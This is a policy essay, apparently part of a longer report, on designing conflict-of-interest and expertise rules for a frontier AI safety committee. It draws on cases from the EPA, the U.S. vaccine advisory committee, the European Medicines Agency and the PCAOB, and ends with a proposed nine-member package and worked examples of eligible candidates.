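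The ban mostly removed academics. Congress's audit arm later found that the share of university members on the Science Advisory Board, the EPA's main group of outside scientists, had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. Pruitt appointed more people from industry, consulting firms and state governments. In the model's terms, the agency lost expertise and may have replaced one bias with another. An industry scientist's employer can gain far more from a weak pollution limit than a professor can from pleasing the EPA.

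Courts rejected the ban in 2020, mainly because the EPA hadn't explained it. In February a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had given no good reason for treating grants as a source of bias, and later struck down the ban. In April a federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency had abandoned its previous policy without properly explaining why. The EPA announced in June that it wouldn't appeal the New York decision. By then the ban had been in force for more than two years.

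Another decision reduced expertise even more clearly. In 2018 Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists on fine particle pollution and left its work to a seven-member general committee. The committee had no epidemiologist, although much of the evidence came from epidemiology. In April 2019 it told Wheeler that its members, like any group of seven people, lacked the expertise to review the evidence, and asked him to bring back the panel. Wheeler instead provided a pool of consultants who answered written questions.

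The disbanded specialists met on their own that October and recommended a stricter limit on particles. Most of the official committee advised keeping the existing limit. The EPA kept it in 2020, then tightened it in 2024 after a new review. The later decision came from a different administration, so it doesn't prove the specialists were right. The episode shows that a committee can fill every seat and meet the legal requirements but still say it can't do the job.

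The rule was badly designed, but the way officials used it probably did more harm. Later administrations replaced members without a conflict rule. In 2021 the EPA's new leadership dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the air committee, saying it wanted to restore the two groups' independence. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed both groups again.

### The removal of the vaccine committee

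The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Its members already faced strict conflict-of-interest limits. *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* describes rigorous screening and notes that vaccine makers give no financial support to the committee or its members.

On June 9, 2025, Kennedy removed all 17 members, arguing in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had long plagued the committee. The article cited a 2009 government report that found omissions on 97% of disclosure forms. But that report covered advisers across the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and many of the omissions were paperwork errors. None of the people Kennedy removed had been on the committee at the time of the report.

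Two months later, Genevieve Kanter, the researcher behind the 2014 drug committee study, and colleagues published better data on the conflicts that vaccine advisers had declared since 2000. On this committee, the share of members with a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or less than one of its 17 members per meeting. The data include only conflicts that members declared, so the true rate could be higher, but they don't support removing everyone.

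Kennedy soon named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew during the financial review. At least two of the others had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a major vaccine maker. That work is also a financial tie, but its bias is against vaccine makers. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine, a policy in place since 1991.

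The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes. He found that the government had probably violated the federal law on advisory committees, which requires a fair balance of views. He said only six of the 15 members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines. The ruling was preliminary, but it treated a lack of expertise as a legal problem, which courts rarely do.

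The existing rules had reduced ties for two decades, with no obvious sign that the committee had become less competent. The damage came from using a conflict-of-interest claim for political ends. Members had declared so few conflicts that removing everyone could do little to reduce financial bias, but it removed nearly all of the committee's experience at once.

A safety committee would be an easy target for the same tactic. Nearly every AI expert has some past connection to a lab, as Collin Burns did, so a government that disliked a decision could always find a tie to object to. To make it much harder to remove 17 people in a day, the statute should require the government to name the member, the tie and the matter it affected whenever it removes someone over a conflict. The independent ethics office that decides on waivers should have to confirm the facts first, and the member should be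 able to respond.

### D&A Pharma and the cost of loose rules

Weak conflict rules can also undermine a committee's work. In 2020 the European Medicines Agency advised against approving Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence made by the French company D&A Pharma. The company asked for a second review, for which the agency consulted outside experts. After the European Commission refused to approve the drug, D&A Pharma sued, arguing among other things that some of those experts had ties to competing products.

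A lower EU court rejected the case in 2022. In March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling and annulled the refusal. The company needed to show that an expert's work on a rival product could raise a legitimate doubt about impartiality, but it didn't have to prove bias. This applied even though the experts only gave advice and the agency's own committee made the recommendation.

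The ruling also affected companies that had nothing to do with the case. Apellis, an American drug maker, announced that the ruling would send its application for an eye drug back to an earlier stage. The agency then required experts who join for a single question to follow the same stricter rules as committee members.

Apart from the drug industry's warnings, there is little evidence yet on whether the stricter policy has reduced bias or expertise. A rule that was too loose caused the damage in this case, and officials seem to have applied it in good faith. The drug still had no approval four years after the refusal, and neither patients nor the company had a reliable answer about whether it worked.

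The case suggests that nonvoting experts aren't always harmless. A waiver might let a conflicted specialist explain evidence to an AI committee without voting, but a lab could still argue that the specialist influenced the result. The committee can reduce this risk by hearing the specialist in a recorded session, letting the lab respond, and having someone without ties check the main technical claims. The law should also explicitly permit such testimony, so that the committee doesn't have to rely on its own policy in court.

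### Signs that a committee has lost competence

The EPA's air committee told the government that it lacked expertise, but most committees that lack it won't say so. Members may not know what they are missing, and those who do may not want to admit it. Someone outside the committee, such as an auditor who reports to the legislature, should track the following signs.

| Sign | What to count |
|---|---|
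| Missing skills | Days on which no voting member has one of the essential skills, such as reading training evidence |
| Lost candidates | People who turn down or fail to get a seat, with separate totals for conflicts, pay and other reasons |
| Decisions without a specialist | Cases in which every member with the relevant skill was absent or recused |
| Unanswered requests | Times the committee asks for more expertise, and how long it waits |
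| Dependence on the lab | Share of the decisive test results that the committee's staff did not reproduce or check against raw data |
| Missed flaws | Known errors that members fail to find in old safety cases |
| Late discoveries | Problems that emerge after a release although the evidence was already in the file |

The first three are easy to count and would have signaled a problem with the muraglitazar meeting, but they depend on an honest record of who has which skill. The vaccine committee had 15 members in March 2026, so counting only empty seats would have suggested nothing was wrong.

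Late discoveries are the most serious sign, but they come too late to prevent harm, and a lucky committee may go years without one. An auditor can learn very little from unanimous votes. In Lurie and colleagues' sample, 34 of the 76 votes on drugs were unanimous, even though the committees at the time included many leading experts.

Testing members on old safety cases is probably the best way to measure what a committee loses by excluding experts. An auditor could take several cases with 20 known flaws in total, remove the names, and give them to the committee and, under a confidentiality agreement, to a group of experts whom the conflict rules exclude. If the members found nine flaws and the excluded experts found 15, the rules would appear to be keeping out useful knowledge. The auditor should repeat the test with new cases before drawing that conclusion, since a gap of six could partly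 be luck. If the two groups did equally well, the committee could keep its strict rules with little harm to its judgment.

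## Composing a committee that is both independent and competent

A safety committee can be independent and competent as a body even if few of its members are both. A statute can reserve a fixed number of seats for former lab staff, give voting members without ties an expert staff, have the committee hear experts with ties without letting them vote, or seat employees of rival labs together. Each design gives the experts a different role, which affects who can challenge them when they are wrong.

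### Exactly two accountants

Congress created the PCAOB, the audit regulator, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It wanted people who understood audits but didn't want accountants to run their own regulator. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7211*, requires two of the board's five members, "and only 2", to be current or former certified public accountants. An accountant who becomes chair must have been out of practice for at least five years. The other three members must understand financial disclosure and auditors' duties.

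All five members serve full time and may not take other work. They can't receive money from an audit firm, apart from a fixed pension on the firm's standard terms. Terms last five years, expire in different years, and are limited to two per person.

The quota is both a minimum and a maximum, so the board always has some accountants but never a majority of them. An AI statute could easily copy that, but it would have to define who counts as an expert. States license accountants, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, nobody yet has the criteria or the institutions to certify AI evaluators. If the statute also copied the words "have been", someone who left a lab in 2019 could fill an expert seat without ever having seen a lab train a reasoning model. The definition should require recent work on training, testing or securing frontier models, perhaps a year of it within the past four.

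### The audit board's record

PCAOB inspectors check a sample of audits and publish the share in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Across all inspected firms, that share fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the board. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

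The last drop is suspiciously large. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a figure of 14–17%. Ernst & Young (EY) went from 28% to 5% in one year, which would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The firms may have improved, or the PCAOB may have been more lenient. The article leans toward the second explanation but says this is speculation, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

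The board was under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019, according to the PCAOB (2026), so he satisfies the five-year rule. The second accountant appears to be George Botic, a former head of inspections. The other three members are an economist, a lawyer and a former credit union regulator.

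The board had the same quota when its inspectors faulted a quarter of the big firms' audits as when they faulted 8%, so the quota can't explain the change. There is also no comparable board without a quota to test its effect against. The power to dismiss members may matter more. Daniel Goelzer, the founding member quoted earlier, told Ho that since the Supreme Court held that the SEC could remove members at will, the SEC has customarily replaced the board when political control changes. As a result, he finds it harder to see members as purely technical experts.

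The quota also doesn't deal with individual conflicts. According to the blog, Congress should ask whether former staff of the big firms, now at the board or the SEC, recused themselves from their old employers' reports. Nothing suggests that they failed to, but outsiders can't check. A safety committee should publish the names of the members who recuse themselves in each case.

The board is still operating. Its fifth member took office in August 2026, more than six months after the SEC appointed him (Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). Later that month, the board was preparing to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, about 3% less than in 2026, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year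 strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

A quota guarantees little more than a credential. Two accountants can be timid, out of date or wrong in the same way, and three colleagues who have never done an audit may defer to them. But a quota does limit what a hostile government can do. Even in 2026 the SEC had to leave two seats for accountants. The health secretary faced no such quota when replacing the vaccine committee, and a judge later had to decide what a fair balance of members meant, which is much harder than checking whether two seats went to accountants.

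### Independent voters with expert staff

Under the second design, no voting member has ties to a lab, and a technical staff examines the models. The audit board works partly like this. Most of its employees work on inspections, and the statute lets it pay them at rates comparable to those in the private sector.

Critics say such inspectors lack the depth of practicing auditors, according to *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. An AI safety committee could largely solve that problem by offering high pay and hiring staff who recently worked at labs. A harder problem is that voting members who can't judge the staff's work must either accept it or overrule it for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

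The audit board's procedure shows how this could happen. A firm sees the draft report before publication and has 30 days to challenge its findings. The board can then change them, and the firm can still ask the SEC for a review. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding advised that there had never been a better time to challenge findings successfully. The public doesn't see the draft, so it can't tell whether the board changed a finding to correct a mistake or to favor the firm.

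A safety committee can reduce this risk by publishing the staff's recommendation alongside its decision, without the trade secrets, and explaining any difference. The voting members also need a way to check the staff's findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a panel with no part in the original evaluation should re-examine disputed findings, funded from a protected reserve. Their proposal is meant for disputes raised by companies, but any two members of a safety committee should also be able to request a re-examination. Otherwise only the lab would have the means to challenge the staff.

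### Experts who advise without voting

A committee can also use people with ties to labs for the parts of a case that need their expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommends this for private auditors. The person who leads an audit should hold no direct equity in the lab and disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that owns the lab's shares. Anyone else may hold equity but must disclose it. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent lab employees could work as subcontractors with "a very specific technical remit" instead of leading the audit.

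The obvious way to abuse this arrangement is for the lead to act as a front while a conflicted subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict rule, and that leads should sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing only partly solves the problem, because it makes leads responsible for the findings but doesn't help them notice that the subcontractor left something out.

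The committee could weigh an adviser's statements differently depending on whom they benefit. Suppose an adviser with shares in lab A reports a flaw in lab A's monitoring. The adviser loses money by reporting it, and the staff can check whether the flaw exists. If the same adviser reports no flaws, that is much weaker evidence, because the statement protects the value of the shares and is hard to check. The staff can also check a report of a flaw at lab B, but that report may serve the adviser's interests. The committee should therefore use advisers with ties mainly to suggest where to look, and never rely on their word alone that a model is safe.

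Advisers from evaluation firms may hold no equity in labs but still depend on them for income. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earned all its fees equally from five labs would get 20% from each, exceeding both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. The firm could also reduce each lab's share by taking on other clients.

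The D&A Pharma case showed that even advisers without a vote can put a decision at legal risk. The committee should let the lab respond to the adviser, put its own questions in writing, and send the adviser out before the discussion.

### Rivals on the same board

The last design gives seats to people who still work at labs. Warner's bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026, does this for a board that writes standards. A rival lab's engineers may be the best people to find a weakness in a safety case, because they know the methods and have a strong incentive to look carefully.

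Audit firms used to review one another in a similar way. According to research summarized by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, their reports contained useful information about audit quality. But the firms chose their own reviewers, and were significantly more likely to switch after an unfavorable opinion. Firms can't choose the PCAOB's inspectors, who also have no current ties to audit firms. *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (LSE Business Review, 2016) notes that some people describe the change to PCAOB inspections as trading expertise for independence. The research suggests that the problems with peer review came at least partly from letting firms pick their reviewers.

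Taking that choice away would not make lab employees safe voters on an AI committee. They would gain from delaying a competitor and from keeping standards low for everyone, so their biases would cancel out in some cases and add up in others. They would also see a competitor's secrets. Merging companies handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of business decisions it could affect. A lab employee could join such a team for one review, but would then have to stay away from related work at their own lab for months, and few labs would lend their best people on those terms.

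It is better to let rival labs submit evidence. If lab B knows of an attack that works on models like lab A's, it can send the method to the committee's staff, who can try it. Lab B doesn't need a vote or access to lab A's files to do this, and the staff can ignore any claim they can't reproduce.

### What members without lab experience can learn

Most members will never have trained a frontier model under any of these designs. They can still learn to question people who have. Much of what Brundage and colleagues expect from a good evaluation comes down to questions that a careful outsider can ask:

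- Did the testers also try a version of the model without its safeguards?
- Did they decide what would count as a failure before they saw the results?
- Is the model they tested the one that the lab will release?
- Did the people who attacked the safeguards have enough skill and time?
- What did the lab decline to show, and why?

The last question is useful even without a technical answer. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator should be able to conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so that a lab gains nothing by withholding evidence. A committee should have the same option. If a member doesn't understand an explanation after two attempts, and the staff can't explain it either, the member has a good reason to vote for more testing.

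Academics can teach committee members statistics and test design. Government institutes can compare models from several labs, and independent evaluators can describe what labs show outsiders and what they withhold. The committee should hear from all three groups because each depends on labs in a different way.

Forensic laboratories test their examiners with samples whose answers are known. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to face similar tests, some hidden among real cases. Committee members could also train on the old safety cases that an auditor uses to test the committee. Two months of training before a member's first vote seems about right, but there is no evidence yet on how quickly someone can learn this work.

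Outside help is expensive enough to need its own budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one costs $1 million or more. Four basic audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, adding 7–14% to the $17.4 million budget estimated earlier for a committee paid at financial-regulator rates.

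### Relying on the labs' own AI tools

A committee with seven days to read a safety case will probably use AI to search the logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize information too sensitive for auditors to see directly. But the most capable tools come from the companies the committee oversees. A lab might be able to see the committee's questions, or change or withdraw the model during a review. A summary could also leave out a crucial log entry without members knowing it existed.

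The danger depends on the task. For the blog post about the audit board, Claude, Anthropic's model, calculated how likely the inspection results were to occur by chance. Its author checked the calculation, and anyone with the figures can repeat it. But nobody can check a summary of 10 million log entries without going back to the logs.

A committee should never rely on a lab's model alone to read that lab's files. Using two models from different companies is safer. If each independently missed 10% of the important entries, both would miss only 1%. In practice they would probably miss many of the same entries, because developers train their models on similar data. Staff should therefore also read a random sample. For the most sensitive files, the committee can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers, although such a model may be less capable. The committee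 should pay the normal price for commercial tools, because a discount would be a gift from a lab, and its contracts should forbid labs from reading, keeping or training on its queries.

### A package for nine members

The package below combines the first three designs and does not let current lab employees vote. It assumes a full-time federal committee that oversees five labs, with staggered four-year terms and the pay and limits on later jobs suggested earlier. The first table sets out the rules on ties.

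| | Voting members and substitutes | Technical staff | Outside advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab equity in the household | None in any lab; no votes or lab files until the sale | None in any lab; no lab files until the sale | Allowed with a public waiver |
| Recent work at a lab | Out of its models for 12 months, or 24 after a senior role | Can't lead a review of its models for 12 months | No wait, but must disclose it |
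| Grant, credits or contract from a lab | Ends before the first vote, then out of that lab's models for 12 months | Same as voting members | Must disclose it |
| Role in a decision | Votes | Drafts findings and makes a recommendation | Answers written questions or testifies, then leaves |

The second table gives the rest of the package and says what each choice rests on. Most of the exact numbers are judgments.

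| Part | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Exactly three former lab staff, each from a different lab; two evaluators or government researchers; two academics; two people from other safety fields, such as aviation or medicine | Judgment, using the audit board's quota as a model |
| Ban on voters' equity | Covers every lab, not just the one under review | Evidence from drug committees, which is mixed and involves much smaller sums |
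| Sale deadline | 90 days from the first day a sale is possible; labs must release members from lock-ups | The 90 days follow federal practice; the release is a judgment |
| Quorum | Five voters, including at least one former lab employee; no decision with fewer than four votes in favor | Drug and air pollution committees have lacked a key specialist; the numbers are judgments |
| Substitutes | Three, appointed in advance, who step in according to a fixed order | Judgment |
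| Waivers | An outside ethics office publishes each one before the meeting; no votes; at most two people with waivers per case | Evidence that a loose cap does little; the number is a judgment |
| Review | Starts automatically when vacancies or recusals pass set limits | Past vacancies show the need; the limits are judgments |

Three seats for former lab staff look feasible if people can join straight away and sell their shares. Under the earlier assumptions about the candidate pool, about 120 former staff would then be eligible, compared with only 20 under a two-year wait and a ban on shareholders. If one in ten accepts, the number of candidates for the three seats rises from two to 12.

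The quorum rule requires four votes so that three people can't block a model when only five are present. The three substitutes should be a former employee of a fourth lab, an evaluator or academic, and someone from another safety field. They follow the same rules on ties to labs and do the same training as regular members. They serve in a fixed order so that the chair can't choose one who is likely to vote a certain way. If the committee still can't form a quorum, it should get one 14-day extension.

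The limit on waivers is an absolute number because the FDA never reached its percentage limits. It covers both outside advisers and members who haven't yet sold their shares, so nobody can avoid it by changing a person's title.

An auditor who reports to the legislature should start a review if any of these things happen:

- two of the nine seats stay vacant for more than 90 days
- recusals exceed 15% of all possible votes over a year
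- no former lab employee votes in more than one case in ten.

The 15% figure is about twice what the package should produce. If three members each sit out cases from one lab in five during their first year, and each lab brings the same number of cases, the committee loses 6.7% of its possible votes. A much higher rate would mean the rules exclude more people than the drafters expected.

A seat should count as vacant when its term expires, even if the member stays on. In August 2017 the audit board had one empty seat, two members whose terms had expired and another whose term had two months left, according to the SEC's *James R. Doty, Chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Agrees* (2017). Counting only empty seats would have missed the two expired terms.

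### Three candidates

A researcher who left a lab in early September 2026 and takes office four months later, on January 4, 2027, can fill a lab seat immediately. The researcher owns 100,000 listed shares worth $8.3 million. Before selling them, the researcher obtains a certificate to defer the tax and adopts a preset trading plan. If they still know something important about an unreleased model, the plan has to wait until the lab makes that information public.

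With an early release from the lock-up, the researcher could sell their shares in mid-February, once securities rules allow it. They could then vote on general standards and on the other four labs, and from early September they could also vote on their old lab's models. Altogether they would miss about 6% of a four-year term. Without the early release, a substitute would probably have to vote in their place for much of the first year.

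Suppose a professor owns no shares in AI labs but has a research grant from one, which pays the university $400,000 over two years and also supports two students. The professor takes unpaid leave, and the university either returns the remaining money or moves the project to a colleague outside the professor's group. The professor can then vote on the other four labs immediately and on the lab that funded the grant after 12 months. The statute should say that the university's investments don't count as the professor's own during the leave.

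The students shouldn't lose their funding because their supervisor took a public job. Replacing the whole grant with public money would cost 2.3% of one year's committee budget. A professor who would rather keep the grant can be an adviser instead. This rule rests mostly on judgment. The EPA had no evidence that grants biased its advisers, but a lab has more to gain from a friendly committee member than a scientific agency does.

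Suppose an evaluator's spouse works at a lab and has 30,000 unvested RSUs, worth $2.49 million at $83 a share. A 5% fall in the price would cost the household $124,500, and the couple can't sell. The evaluator therefore can't vote on any lab's models or join the technical staff while the spouse holds the RSUs, but can still advise with a public waiver. If the evaluator reports a weakness at the spouse's lab, the committee should take it very seriously, but it should check any complaint about a competitor before acting on it.

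If the spouse earned only a salary and held no equity, the evaluator could join the committee and stay out of matters involving that lab while the spouse worked there. The stricter rule for equity will sometimes exclude an excellent candidate because of a marriage, which is a real drawback in such a small field. If the auditor finds that the rule excludes many evaluators, the legislature could let them vote on labs that don't compete closely with the spouse's employer, though such labs would be hard to name at present.
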